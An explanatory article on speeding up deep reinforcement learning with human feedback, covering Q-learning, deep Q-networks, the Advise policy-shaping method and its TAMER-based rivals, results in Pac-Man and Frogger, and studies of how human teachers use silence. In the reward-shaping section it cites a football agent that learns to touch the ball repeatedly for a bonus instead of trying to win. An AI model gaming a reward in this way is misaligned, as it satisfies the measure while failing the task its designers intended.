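# Using human feedback to speed up deep reinforcement learning: when an agent should listen, exploit or explore

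## What the agent learns and what a human teacher can add

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. Deep reinforcement learning adds a neural network, which lets the agent work from raw input such as the images on a screen. The method is slow, and an agent may need millions of samples of experience before it plays a video game well, according to the survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019). Feedback from a person can shorten the process, since someone watching can often tell which move is right long before the agent learns it. But people make mistakes, get tired and stop responding, so at each step the agent has to choose whether to take the teacher's advice, follow what it has already learned, or try something at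 random. Lin, Harrison and colleagues (2017) framed the problem as this three-way choice in *Explore, Exploit or Listen*, using an agent that searches for an object in the mazes of a Minecraft-like game.

### States, rewards and Q-values

At any moment the agent is in some state, such as standing on a certain block of the maze and facing north. It picks one of a fixed set of actions, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. In the mazes of Lin and colleagues, the agent loses one point for each step and earns 100 for picking up the object, so the shortest route gives the highest total. This set-up is called a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state. The agent does not know the reward function or the transition function in advance. It has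 to find a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, that earns as much reward as possible in the long run.

The immediate reward is a poor guide to which action is best. In the maze, the agent loses one point whether it steps towards the object or away from it. The agent therefore estimates a Q-value for each action in each state, which is the total future reward it can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. Later rewards count for less in this total, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

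An example in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows the effect of the discount factor γ. Three cells lie in a row with a goal at the far end. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0. With γ at 0, only the final move into the goal has any value, so the agent gets no guidance in the other cells. With γ at 1, an agent in the middle cell has no reason to prefer the direct path, since a detour leads to the same total reward. With γ at 0.9, the correct moves have values of 1, 0.9 and 0.81, counting back from the goal, so the shortest path has the highest value.

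Q-learning is a standard method for finding these values by trial and error. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, the agent corrects its old estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over all actions a′ possible in the new state. The first two terms in the brackets form the target, which is a slightly better-informed estimate than the old one because it includes a reward the agent actually received. The learning rate α sets how much of the gap between the two estimates the agent closes in each update.

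Suppose all estimates in the row of cells start at zero, and in its first attempt the agent wanders until it steps from the third cell into the goal. With α at 1, the estimated value of that move becomes 1. In the second attempt, the agent moves from the second cell to the third. The reward is 0 and the best value in the third cell is 1, so the target is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the estimate rises to 0.9. (With α at 0.5, it would rise to 0.45.) In the third attempt, the estimate for moving from the first cell to the second rises to 0.81. The value spreads backwards from the goal one cell at a time, but only after the agent has reached the goal once.

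### The deep Q-network and its loss

A table with one entry per state and action works for three cells, but it is impractical for screen images because there are far too many to list. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the table with a neural network called the deep Q-network, or DQN. It takes the last four frames of the game, reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and outputs the Q-values for all possible actions in a single pass. They trained it on seven Atari games for 10 million frames. It beat earlier learning methods on six of the games and a human expert on three. Lin and colleagues used the same network, adapted to Minecraft's images and controls.

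The training loss is the square of the bracket in the Q-learning formula, averaged over a batch of remembered steps. The bracket is the gap between the network's prediction for an action and the target, which is the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. That value usually comes from an older copy of the same network. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 10,000 steps as a typical interval between updates of the copy. The targets therefore shift as the network changes, whereas the correct answers in ordinary supervised learning are fixed before training begins.

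A low loss therefore means only that the network's estimates agree with each other from one step to the next, not that they are right or that the agent plays well. An agent that has never found any reward and predicts zero everywhere has a loss of zero. This matters because the arbiter of Lin and colleagues, which chooses between a random action, the network's action and the teacher's, uses the loss to determine how much to rely on the network.

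### Random exploration and other people's actions

An agent that always took the action with the highest Q-value might never discover a better one. The usual remedy is epsilon-greedy, in which the agent picks an action at random with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the best one it knows. Mnih and colleagues started with ε at 1, so that every action was random, and lowered it to 0.1 over the first million frames. The rule is crude because it ignores how far apart the Q-values are. With two actions and ε at 0.1, the agent picks the lower-valued action 5% of the time whether the estimates are 9 and 1 or 5.1 and 4.9.

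Random moves do not spoil the estimates, because the target uses the value of the best next action, even if the agent takes a different one. SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next, so it learns how good the agent's present behaviour is, random moves included. Q-learning is "off-policy", meaning that it can learn the values of the best policy from steps that another policy produced. Mnih and colleagues relied on this when they stored the last million frames and trained on random samples from them, most of which came from older versions of the agent. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, Q-learning could also learn from the logs of a system that never used reinforcement learning.

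The agent can learn from a teacher's advice just as easily. It carries out the advised action, receives a reward and a new state from the environment, and updates its values as usual. Bad advice wastes the agent's time, but the agent still records accurately what happens after a bad move. However, the proof that Q-learning reaches the correct values applies to values stored in a table, and it requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, which an agent that always obeyed its teacher would not do. With neural networks, off-policy learning can even diverge, as Mnih and colleagues note.

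### Why chance is not enough

In a maze with k possible actions at each step, only one of them right, and a single reward after n right moves in a row, an agent that moves at random reaches the reward with probability (1/k)ⁿ. With four actions, that is one attempt in 1,048,576 for ten moves and about one in 1.1 trillion for twenty.

Theorists call this kind of problem a combination lock. Epsilon-greedy does no better on it than pure chance. As *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) explains, if the Q-values start at zero, they all stay at zero until the agent has hit the whole correct sequence once, so the "greedy" part of the rule has no information to use. Whitehead proved more generally in 1991 that the number of observations such an agent needs grows exponentially with the number of steps to the goal, a result restated in *Success Probability of Exploration* (2016). The lock is an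 extreme case, but *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) treats a similar chain as representative of tasks with rare rewards, including the notoriously hard Atari game Montezuma's Revenge.

Most mazes are easier than a lock because the agent can turn round after a wrong move. The penalty for each step in Lin and colleagues' maze also helps, because if estimates start near zero, actions the agent has already tried look worse than untried ones. Even so, their agent without a teacher was erratic on the harder map. It sometimes found a good policy by luck, but often ran out of time first.

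*Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) describes a teacher by its consistency C, the probability that a piece of feedback is correct, and its likelihood L, the probability that it gives feedback on a given step. If the teacher names an action at every step, is right 80% of the time, and the agent always obeys, the chance of ten right moves in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or about one in nine. If the teacher names an action on only half of the steps and the agent moves at random on the rest, the chance of a right move falls to 0.525 and the chance of ten in a row to about one in 630. That is still about 1,700 times more likely than if the agent moved at random on every step. A flawed and often silent teacher can therefore help a great deal, especially before the agent has seen its first reward.

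### Advice, evaluation and demonstration

The teacher in this calculation gives action advice, naming an action before the agent moves. Evaluative feedback comes afterwards and indicates only whether the move was right or wrong. It carries less information, since with four actions a "wrong" still leaves three candidates. Because people take time to react, the agent may also apply a late "wrong" to the action after the one the teacher meant. But the teacher only has to be able to judge the task, not do it. Zhang and colleagues cite an agent trained on such feedback that came to play better than its trainers.

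In a demonstration, the teacher performs the task and the agent receives a record of the states and the teacher's action in each. The agent can copy the record directly or use it as a starting point for its own learning. Demonstrations contain a lot of information but take a lot of work to collect, and for some tasks nobody can produce a good one. *CueLearner* (2025) uses one intermediate form, relative feedback, in which the person picks from a few options to indicate how the agent should change its action, without having to know the best action.

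People seem to prefer giving an agent advice to telling it whether its actions were right or wrong. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) describes an experiment by Krening and Feigh in which action advice needed less training time than right-or-wrong feedback, produced better results and gave users a better experience. However, advice requires a teacher who knows a nearly optimal action, which is a strong requirement in a hard task.

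The best-known use of human feedback today, training language models on human preferences, works differently. The environment supplies no reward, so people compare pairs of outputs or short clips of behaviour, and a model learns a reward function that predicts which they will prefer. The agent then learns to maximise that function. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, separate this approach from "human-in-the-loop" reinforcement learning, where the teacher speeds up or improves the learning of a task. In preference learning the person defines the goal, so wrong preferences can give the agent the wrong goal. In the maze, the 100 points for the object already define the goal. The person only helps the agent reach it sooner, and bad advice does not change the rewards. Lin and colleagues thought the two approaches could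 work together, but left the combination to later research.

### Four difficulties

Lin and colleagues list four obstacles to using human feedback in a 3D world. One is that feedback is inconsistent, because teachers misunderstand the task, get tired or make mistakes. Another is that it is intermittent, because nobody comments on every action. An agent that turns feedback into numbers must therefore assign a number to silence as well. Zero is not neutral where ordinary rewards are negative. In a maze where each step earns a reward of −1, for example, zero is better than the usual reward.

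The third difficulty is the mismatch in scale between human feedback and the environment's reward. The obvious way to use a "right" or a "wrong" is reward shaping, which adds a bonus or a penalty to the environment's reward. If the bonus is too small, it barely affects what the agent learns, and if it is too large, it outweighs the task's own reward. Griffith and colleagues tried bonuses of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 points in small versions of two arcade games, Pac-Man and Frogger. Both games gave 500 points for winning and took away 500 for losing, yet reward shaping worked best with a bonus of 100 in Pac-Man and 1 in Frogger.

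Extra reward can also change what the agent learns to do. *Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a football-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball and may learn to touch it repeatedly without trying to win. To prevent this, the bonus for moving from s to s′ must have the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is a fixed score for each state, so that the agent gains nothing by going round in circles. Griffith and colleagues point out that occasional and inconsistent human comments do not meet this condition. They proposed policy shaping, which leaves the reward alone and uses feedback to change the probabilities of the actions directly.

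The last obstacle is that the agent has to infer its state from pixels. In Griffith and colleagues' Pac-Man, played on a five-by-five grid, the agent knows which state it is in and can count the "right" and "wrong" labels for each action there. The Minecraft agent sees only a first-person view, which the experimenters rotated at random by up to two degrees after each action. The same spot therefore produces many different images, and two different corridors can look almost identical, so it is unclear which states a comment should apply to. A human teacher is also most useful in places that look alike, because they often understand that two similar views call for different moves.

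### Teachers made of code

Most experiments in this field replace the person with a simulated teacher, which many papers call an oracle. Griffith and colleagues labelled the best action in every state by hand before the experiments began, and Lin and colleagues did the same for every position and direction in their mazes. A program then gives correct or incorrect feedback, or none, at rates the experimenter chooses, so the effects of C and L can be measured separately. A simulated teacher can also give feedback over more episodes than any volunteer could sit through. Each learning curve in *Policy Shaping* averages 500 runs of 300 episodes, which makes 150,000 episodes for one method under one condition.

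Simulated feedback is convenient, but *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018) objects that tests using it show how fast the agent learns and miss how frustrating the agent is to teach. Real teachers also answer late, and Arzate Cruz and Igarashi report that they give less feedback over time. Their errors are probably different too. Lin and colleagues' simulated teacher makes mistakes at random and will sometimes tell the agent repeatedly to walk into a wall, which hardly any person would do. Someone who has misread the map will give the same plausible wrong answer at the same corner every time, and more feedback from that person will not correct it.

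## Advise: multiplying the teacher's policy by the agent's

In designing Advise, Griffith and colleagues assumed that the teacher always knows the right answer, but that noise sometimes flips a "right" label to "wrong", or the reverse, before it reaches the agent. L is the probability that the teacher labels an action, and C is the probability that a label is correct. Both lie strictly between 0 and 1, and C doesn't measure how sure the teacher is of any one label. The agent uses the labels and C to calculate how likely each action is to be the best one, then multiplies these probabilities by those it has learned from reward.

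### From labels to probabilities

Suppose an action in some state has collected u "right" labels and v "wrong" ones. If the action is optimal, every "right" is a correct label and every "wrong" is an error, so the probability of this record is proportional to C^u × (1 − C)^v. If the action is not optimal, the exponents change places. When both cases are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the action is optimal as the first product divided by the sum of the two. The common factors cancel, and only the difference D = u − v remains:

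P(optimal) = C^D / (C^D + (1 − C)^D)

At C = 0.8, one net "right" gives a probability of 0.8, two give 0.94, and one net "wrong" gives 0.2. Ten "right" labels and nine "wrong" ones give the same probability as a single "right".

At C = 0.55, one net "right" label gives a probability of only 0.55, and it takes seven to reach 0.8. Each comment adds a tenth of a net label on average, so seven net labels require about 70 comments on the same action in the same state. At C = 0.5, the labels are random, so the formula gives 0.5 however many there are. Below 0.5, the formula reverses the labels, since a teacher who is usually wrong is still informative. As long as C is not 0.5 and L is above zero, the labels will eventually identify the best action, even if the agent learns nothing from reward.

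### One best action per state

This formula treats every action separately, so several actions in a state can be optimal at once. For their experiments, Griffith and colleagues used a stricter version in which each state has only one optimal action. A "right" for one action is then also evidence against the others. The probability that action a is the best one is proportional to

C^(D for a) × (1 − C)^(sum of D for all other actions)

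With four actions and C at 0.8, a single "right" gives that action a probability of 0.57 and each of the others 0.14. A single "wrong" gives that action 0.08 and each of the others 0.31. Each net "right" multiplies an action's odds against any other action by C / (1 − C), which is 4 at C = 0.8 and about 1.2 at C = 0.55. Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) write the rule in much the same form in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

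The agent learns more from each label by assuming that each state has only one optimal action, but this is often false. On an open grid, going north and then east is as good as going east and then north. When a reviewer raised this, Griffith and colleagues replied that a teacher who approves of two actions will still make both more likely than the bad ones, only more slowly. Their experiments did not test this claim, because wherever a state had several optimal actions, they subtracted 10 points from the reward for all but one so that only that one remained optimal.

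### The product and its independence assumption

The agent derives one policy, π_F, from the labels and another, π_R, from its own experience. Advise multiplies the two probabilities for each action and rescales the products so that they add up to 1.

Suppose an agent at a junction rates north at 0.6 and east at 0.4, and a teacher's labels for east come to one net "right". At C = 0.8, the teacher's policy is 0.2 for north and 0.8 for east. The products are 0.12 and 0.32, which rescale to about 0.27 and 0.73, so the agent will usually go east. At C = 0.55, the teacher's policy is 0.45 for north and 0.55 for east. The products are 0.27 and 0.22, which rescale to about 0.55 and 0.45, so the agent still favors north. As C approaches 0.5, the teacher's policy becomes nearly even and hardly changes the product. One reviewer was therefore mistaken to object that multiplication gives both sources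 equal weight even when one is less reliable.

Multiplying is correct only if the two sources are conditionally independent, meaning that once the best action is known, the labels carry no further information about the rewards the agent received. Griffith and colleagues took the rule from *Combining probabilities*, a technical note for astronomers by Bailer-Jones and Smith (2011) on problems such as telling stars from quasars by spectrum and brightness. The note's full formula also divides by the prior probability, but this makes no difference if all actions start out equally likely. To explain conditional independence, Bailer-Jones and Smith describe two rugby fans who sit different exams the morning after a late match. If one does badly, the other probably did too, because both may have been at the match. But for someone who already knows whether they went, knowing one student's grade doesn't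 help predict the other's.

The simulated teacher meets this condition because its errors are random draws unrelated to the game. A person watching the game may not meet it. If a ghost happens to catch Pac-Man after a sensible move, the agent lowers its estimate of that move and the person may well call it "wrong", so the product counts the same bad luck twice.

The agent's own policy must also consist of probabilities, which ordinary Q-learning does not provide. Griffith and colleagues therefore used Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a distribution for each Q-value instead of a single estimate. The agent repeatedly draws a value from each action's distribution and counts how often each action has the highest value. If north has the highest value in 600 of 1,000 rounds, its probability is 0.6. This method tends to become certain too early, so they added an exploration parameter and tuned it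 by hand, to 0.5 in Pac-Man and 0.0001 in Frogger. Advise has only one parameter, the estimate of C, but they still had to adjust the underlying learner for each game.

### Three rivals from the TAMER project

The methods that Griffith and colleagues compared with Advise come from work on TAMER, short for "Teaching Agents Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". A TAMER agent receives approval and disapproval from a person. It fits a model that predicts how much the person would approve of each action, then takes the action with the highest prediction, ignoring the environment's reward. In earlier tests, TAMER agents learned much faster than reward-driven ones at first, but many of the reward-driven agents later overtook them. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, concluded that human feedback carries more information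 than the environment's reward but is flawed, while the reward is flawless, and looked for a way to use both.

Knox and Stone tested eight combinations on Mountain Car, in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough momentum to climb one of them. Nineteen people had already trained TAMER agents on the task, and Knox and Stone used two of the resulting models, the best one and one of middling quality. One of the two worst combinations gave the learner the model's prediction as an extra input, and the other added the model's top-rated action as an extra action. The most effective combination added the prediction to the Q-values only when choosing an action. Letting the model choose the action some of the time was almost as effective.

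Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, named these two methods action biasing and control sharing, and tested them on a second task, balancing a pole on a cart. Both worked well again, whereas reward shaping, even at its best setting, made no significant difference to learning. Methods did better the more directly they affected the choice of action and the less they interfered with Q-value updates. Much of the case for treating feedback as information about the policy therefore predates Advise.

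Griffith and colleagues replaced the learned model with a table. Each label becomes a number, +r for "right" and −r for "wrong", stored as H(s, a). A second number, B(s, a), sets how much influence the feedback has. It rises by a constant b whenever the teacher labels that action in that state, and falls by a constant d on every other step. The three methods use these numbers differently:

- Action biasing takes the action with the highest Q(s, a) + B(s, a) × H(s, a), and leaves the stored Q-values alone.
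- Control sharing takes the action with the highest H(s, a) with probability B(s, a), capped at 1. Otherwise the agent chooses as it would without a teacher.
- Reward shaping adds B(s, a) × H(s, a) to the environment's reward, so the feedback gradually becomes part of the Q-values.

### Why the rivals need new settings for each task

Suppose the agent's Q-values are 50 for north and 30 for east, and the teacher has just labelled east "right", with r at 100 and B at 1. Action biasing raises east's score to 130, so the agent goes east. Under control sharing, the agent is certain to go east. Reward shaping adds 100 points to the reward for moving east, which raises that move's Q-value at the next update. All three results are the same whether the teacher is right 80% or 55% of the time.

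If we multiply all the rewards in the game by ten, the Q-values become 500 and 300. Action biasing then gives east a score of only 400, so the agent goes north and the same label no longer changes the decision. In Advise, the label would have the same effect in both games because it acts on probabilities, which do not depend on how many points a game awards.

The decay constant d causes a similar problem. Griffith and colleagues set b to 1 and d to 0.001. If B falls by d at each step, a single label loses all its influence after 1,000 steps. In a small game the agent will have returned to the same state many times by then, but in a large one it may not have returned at all. The best rate of decay therefore depends on how long the agent takes to learn the task. Knox and Stone also chose their settings separately for each task. Under action biasing, the constant that scaled the feedback's influence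 was 100 for Mountain Car and 200 for the cart and pole, while under control sharing it was 2 and 1.

Control sharing has another weakness that better settings would not fix. At each step, either the teacher's labels or the agent's own estimates determine the action, so the agent can never weigh one against the other as in the junction example.

### Results in Pac-Man and Frogger

The two test games were small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. In Pac-Man, the agent had to eat two food pellets on a five-by-five grid while avoiding one ghost. It gained 10 points for each pellet and lost 1 for each time step. In Frogger, the agent had to cross a four-by-four grid with two moving cars and two water hazards. It could move in four directions or stay still. The simulated teacher gave feedback under four conditions: ideal, correct but infrequent, constant but barely reliable, and a moderate case in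 between.

The results table in *Policy Shaping* appears to contain a misprint. It lists L = 0.1 and C = 1.0 under reduced consistency, and L = 1.0 and C = 0.55 under reduced frequency. The text and the titles of the learning curves have these pairs the other way round, which also matches the names. The text also describes control sharing's score of −2.87, in the table's third column, as the worst damage from reduced consistency, but a teacher who is never wrong (C = 1.0) could hardly do so much harm. The headings are therefore right and the pairs under them are swapped, so the scores below use the corrected pairs.

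| Condition | Game | Advise | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal (L = 1.0, C = 1.0) | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Reduced frequency (L = 0.1, C = 1.0) | Pac-Man | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Reduced consistency (L = 1.0, C = 0.55) | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 |
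| | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| Moderate (L = 0.5, C = 0.8) | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 |
| | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Each score compares the total reward over 300 episodes, averaged over 500 runs, with that of the same learner without a teacher. The difference is divided by the highest total the game allows, and a score of zero means that the teacher made no difference.

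Advise has the highest score in six of the eight rows. Its lead is clearest with ideal feedback, especially in Frogger, where it scores almost three times as much as action biasing. With a teacher who is right only 55% of the time, it does no better or worse than an agent with no teacher, whereas the other three methods do worse than that agent in Pac-Man. With reward shaping, the agent could also get stuck in an endless loop when feedback was rare or wrong, and in Frogger this happened with any bonus above 1. In Pac-Man the agent moved back and forth between two neighbouring squares, but only until the ghost came close enough to drive it off.

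The comparison is not quite even, because Advise knew the true value of C in every condition, while the other methods kept the settings that had worked best with ideal feedback. Griffith and colleagues argue that they could not have worked out r, b and d from C, but they also tested action biasing with r at 0, 500 and 1,000. In Pac-Man with moderate feedback, setting r to 1,000 was better than having no feedback. With C at 0.55, the same setting did very badly, and the best value was 0, which means ignoring the teacher. An experimenter who knew that the teacher was barely better than chance could have turned r down, so part of Advise's lead in the low-consistency rows comes from information that the other methods did not receive.

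Action biasing clearly beats Advise in only one case, Pac-Man with moderate feedback, by 0.25 to 0.13. Its small lead in Frogger with reduced consistency is well within the spread of the results. According to Griffith and colleagues, action biasing gives the teacher too much influence, but in this case feedback was frequent enough for that influence to push the agent towards the goal without trapping it in loops. Their test with wrong estimates of C supports this explanation.

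### A larger Frogger and a wrong estimate of C

To test the methods on a larger task, Griffith and colleagues enlarged Frogger to a six-by-six grid with four cars and left all the settings unchanged. The game now had 33,360 states, too many to label by hand, so they ran the learner 500 times for 50,000 episodes each and treated the highest-valued action in each state as correct. With moderate feedback, Advise still learned faster than the agent without a teacher. The three rival methods had almost no effect, which is consistent with each label's influence fading before the agent could use it.

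They also tested Advise with wrong estimates of C. The teacher commented on half of the steps and was right 80% of the time. With an estimate of 0.55, the agent largely ignored good advice and learned about as slowly as it did with no teacher. It learned faster with an estimate of 1.0 than with the true value of 0.8.

The reason is probably that Advise samples actions according to its probabilities. An agent that gives east a 73% chance of being best goes north on 27% of its visits. With C set to 1.0, it always takes the action with the highest net count and uses its own estimates only to break ties. When comments are frequent, later comments soon correct mistakes in the count, and the agent wastes less time on inferior actions. When comments are rare, one mistaken "wrong" can keep the agent away from the best action for a long time. Griffith and colleagues therefore recommend an estimate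 slightly above the true value, but warn that overestimating C can lead to a poor policy if feedback is very infrequent. They did not test this combination. One reviewer asked for results with feedback on fewer than 1% of steps, but the lowest rate in the experiments is 10%.

### Is a count of labels a value after all?

Griffith and colleagues say that Advise does not turn feedback into a reward or a value. A reviewer objected that subtracting the "wrong" labels from the "right" ones to get D does exactly that. Griffith and colleagues agreed that D is a value in the sense that it is a number used to estimate a probability, but said it is not a value in the usual reinforcement learning sense, because it does not measure future reward and is never mixed with the Q-values.

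Taking logarithms of the product makes it easier to judge who is right:

log π(a) = log π_R(a) + D × log(C / (1 − C)) + a constant

The agent starts with its own score for the action and adds a fixed bonus for each net label, 1.39 at C = 0.8 and 0.20 at C = 0.55. Action biasing has the same structure, but it adds its bonus to an estimate in game points, so someone has to find out by trial how many points a "right" is worth. In Advise, the bonus is on a scale of probability, and C alone determines its size.

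Advise differs more from reward shaping than from action biasing, because in reward shaping the feedback changes what the agent learns about the task. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes methods that add to the reward from "reward-adjacent guidance", and under that division both Advise and action biasing count as guidance. Other classifications separate the two. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) distinguishes value shaping, in which advice expresses preferences among actions, from policy shaping, in which advice enters the policy directly, and gives Advise as an example of policy shaping. The logarithm suggests that this difference is small. Griffith and colleagues told the reviewers that Advise is closest in principle to methods like action biasing, and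 that its main novelty is the probabilistic interpretation of feedback.

### What Advise needs in order to work

Advise requires a value for C. The experimenters knew it for their simulated teacher, but a real person's error rate is not known in advance. Erskine and colleagues name this as one of three limitations, along with the restriction to a single teacher and the large amount of feedback required. They estimate C while the agent is learning. Griffith and colleagues left such estimation to later research, together with the problem of late comments. They also made no use of silence, so a step without a label leaves D unchanged, although a teacher may mean something by saying nothing. Later work with human teachers examined this possibility.

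Using a single value of C also treats every label as independent evidence. If a person makes the same mistake about the same corner ten times and C is set to 0.8, the formula puts the odds in favour of the wrong action at about a million to one. Another reviewer raised a subtler case from animal training. To teach a rat to pull a chain, a trainer first rewards it for approaching the chain, then only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it. Advise would keep counting the early "right" labels after the trainer had stopped giving them. Griffith and colleagues replied that such labels guide exploration, and that what the agent has learned from reward should produce the proper behaviour once the labels stop. But the agent must then become certain enough to outweigh the old labels, because D does not fade with time as the influence of feedback does in the rival methods.

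Finally, the agent has to recognise a state when it returns to it. Advise keeps a separate count for every action in every state, so a label in one state has no effect on any other. Giving just one label for each state of the larger Frogger would take 33,360 comments, or more than 18 hours at a comment every two seconds. The TAMER model, by contrast, can predict a person's approval in states the agent has never visited. In the Minecraft mazes, where one spot produces many different images, most counts would stay at zero, and the teacher's policy would rate all actions equally. The agent's policy would be missing too, because a deep Q-network can estimate each action's value for a new image but not the probability that the action is best.

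## Twenty-six human teachers and the meaning of their silence

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise only with a simulated teacher. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, tried the method with labels from 26 volunteers on a university campus. They expected people to be useful but worse than a simulated teacher, and found that people were better. The volunteers stayed silent on about 30% of the moves they watched. Advise ignores moves without labels, so Cederborg and colleagues tested whether the agent could learn from the silence.

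### Identical games under three instructions

The volunteers watched five-minute videos of Pac-Man games that the experimenters had played, rather than teaching a live agent. Some games ended in a win and some in death. After each move Pac-Man stood still for a moment, and the volunteer could press one key for "correct action", another for "bad action", or neither. The pause gave people time to react, so late feedback was less of a problem than in a live game. Everyone judged the same moves, so nobody produced better labels just by seeing more useful situations.

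Each volunteer first played the game for five minutes and practised on one video. They then judged two more videos, on boards 2 and 3, without guidance about silence. The experimenters then split the volunteers into two groups of 13, keeping the groups similar in playing skill, amount of feedback and share of positive feedback. They told one group that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better. Both groups judged the same two videos again, mirrored so that they looked like new games.

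The learner was a Q-learning agent with a table of values. It converted its Q-values to probabilities with Boltzmann exploration, in which an action's probability is proportional to e^(Q/τ). With the temperature τ at 1.5, an action whose Q-value is 1.5 points higher than another's is 2.7 times as likely. The agent multiplied these probabilities by those from the labels, as in Advise, with C set to 0.7 for every teacher. Cederborg and colleagues used the version of the formula that treats each action separately.

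The simulated teacher came from a Q-learning agent that had found a policy that always won. It approved recorded moves that matched this policy and disapproved of those that did not, but gave no label to moves the Q-learning agent had never tried.

The agent received all the labels before its first game and then played 1,000 games. The scores below are the average reward that its current best policy would earn over those games. They mainly measure how fast the agent learned, because it eventually mastered both boards even without a teacher.

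| Source of the labels | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People without guidance about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means "bad" | 459 | 410 |

The simulated teacher added 18 points on each board, while people without guidance added 36 on board 2 and 59 on board 3. The published margins of error are too narrow because they treat 780 learning runs as independent, although the labels came from 26 people. For people without guidance on board 3, the published margin is only 4 points. Counting each person once would widen it to at most about 23 points, still well below their 41-point lead over the simulated teacher.

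### Why people beat the simulated teacher

Cederborg and colleagues found that some of the simulated teacher's labels were clearly bad. The teacher compared moves with only one winning policy, so it marked a move as wrong even when the move led to a win by another route, whereas a person could approve of several good strategies. The simulated teacher's labels were sound where only one move would work, such as when Pac-Man had a single escape from the ghost.

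Griffith and colleagues could not have seen this effect, because every state in their games had a single best action. On a board with several good routes, a teacher with one winning policy has a C of 1 when judged against that policy, but a lower C when judged by the standard of the game. If an experimenter then flips 20% of its labels to imitate a person with a C of 0.8, the teacher's C by the game's standard is below 0.8. Results with a simulated teacher are therefore not an upper limit on what people can achieve.

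In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) concluded that synthetic labels, which come from simulated teachers, are good enough for developing and comparing methods, but a good substitute for human labels only in some circumstances. They compared simulated teachers with a crowd of people on simulated standing, walking and running tasks. The teachers chose the better of two behaviours instead of labelling single actions. Agents did better with human labels early in training and with synthetic labels towards the end.

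Many methods never get past that stage. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review of preference-based algorithms from 2012 to 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of them with people other than themselves. *Decomposition and Foresight* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) raises the practical objection that no simulated teacher exists for a real problem that nobody has solved yet.

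### Reading silence as approval

The scores in the table appear to come from an agent that ignored silence. This would explain why the group that was told silence meant "good" did so badly. They were instructed to press "correct" only when sure that Pac-Man had made the best move, so many decent moves received no label. The other group pressed "correct" for any reasonable move and scored almost as well as people without guidance. Boredom with the repeated videos is an unlikely cause, since both groups watched them twice.

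Cederborg and colleagues then used the labels from the first round, before the new instructions, to test whether the agent should ignore silence, count it as "right" or count it as "wrong". Counting it as "right" worked best on both boards, and was also the better choice with labels from the people who had been told that silence meant "bad".

One possible explanation is that people naturally say nothing when they see nothing wrong, and instructions can't overcome the habit. Cederborg and colleagues suggest this but also give a simpler explanation. They replaced the volunteers' judgements with a "good" label for every recorded move, and then with a "bad" one. The agent did significantly better with the "good" labels. The recorded moves were better than chance, since the recorded Pac-Man won some of its games and one that moves at random almost always dies. An inexperienced agent therefore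 gains by preferring any recorded move to an unrecorded one, whatever the volunteers meant by their silence.

Reading silence as approval in effect turns the videos into demonstrations by the experimenters. Separating the two explanations would require repeating the test with recordings of bad play, where reading silence as approval would help only if people meant it that way.

### Inferring what a teacher means by silence

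In other experiments, many people were silent when the agent was wrong. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) asked people online to train a cartoon dog to chase rats, which approached from 12 points around the screen. After each move, the person could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. The researchers classified each training session by whether the person responded to more than half of the correct moves and to more than half of the incorrect ones.

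In the first two studies, people were reward-focused in 125 sessions, usually rewarding correct moves and ignoring incorrect ones. They responded to both kinds in 93 sessions (a balanced strategy), mainly punished in 6, and rarely responded at all in 3. Many of these volunteers came from dog-training groups, and trainers often withhold a treat to signal a mistake. Among paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk who trained the same dog, 85% of sessions were balanced and 14% reward-focused. Replacing the dog with a robot made no significant difference. The meaning of silence therefore depends on the teacher, and an agent that interprets it the same way for everyone will misinterpret some people.

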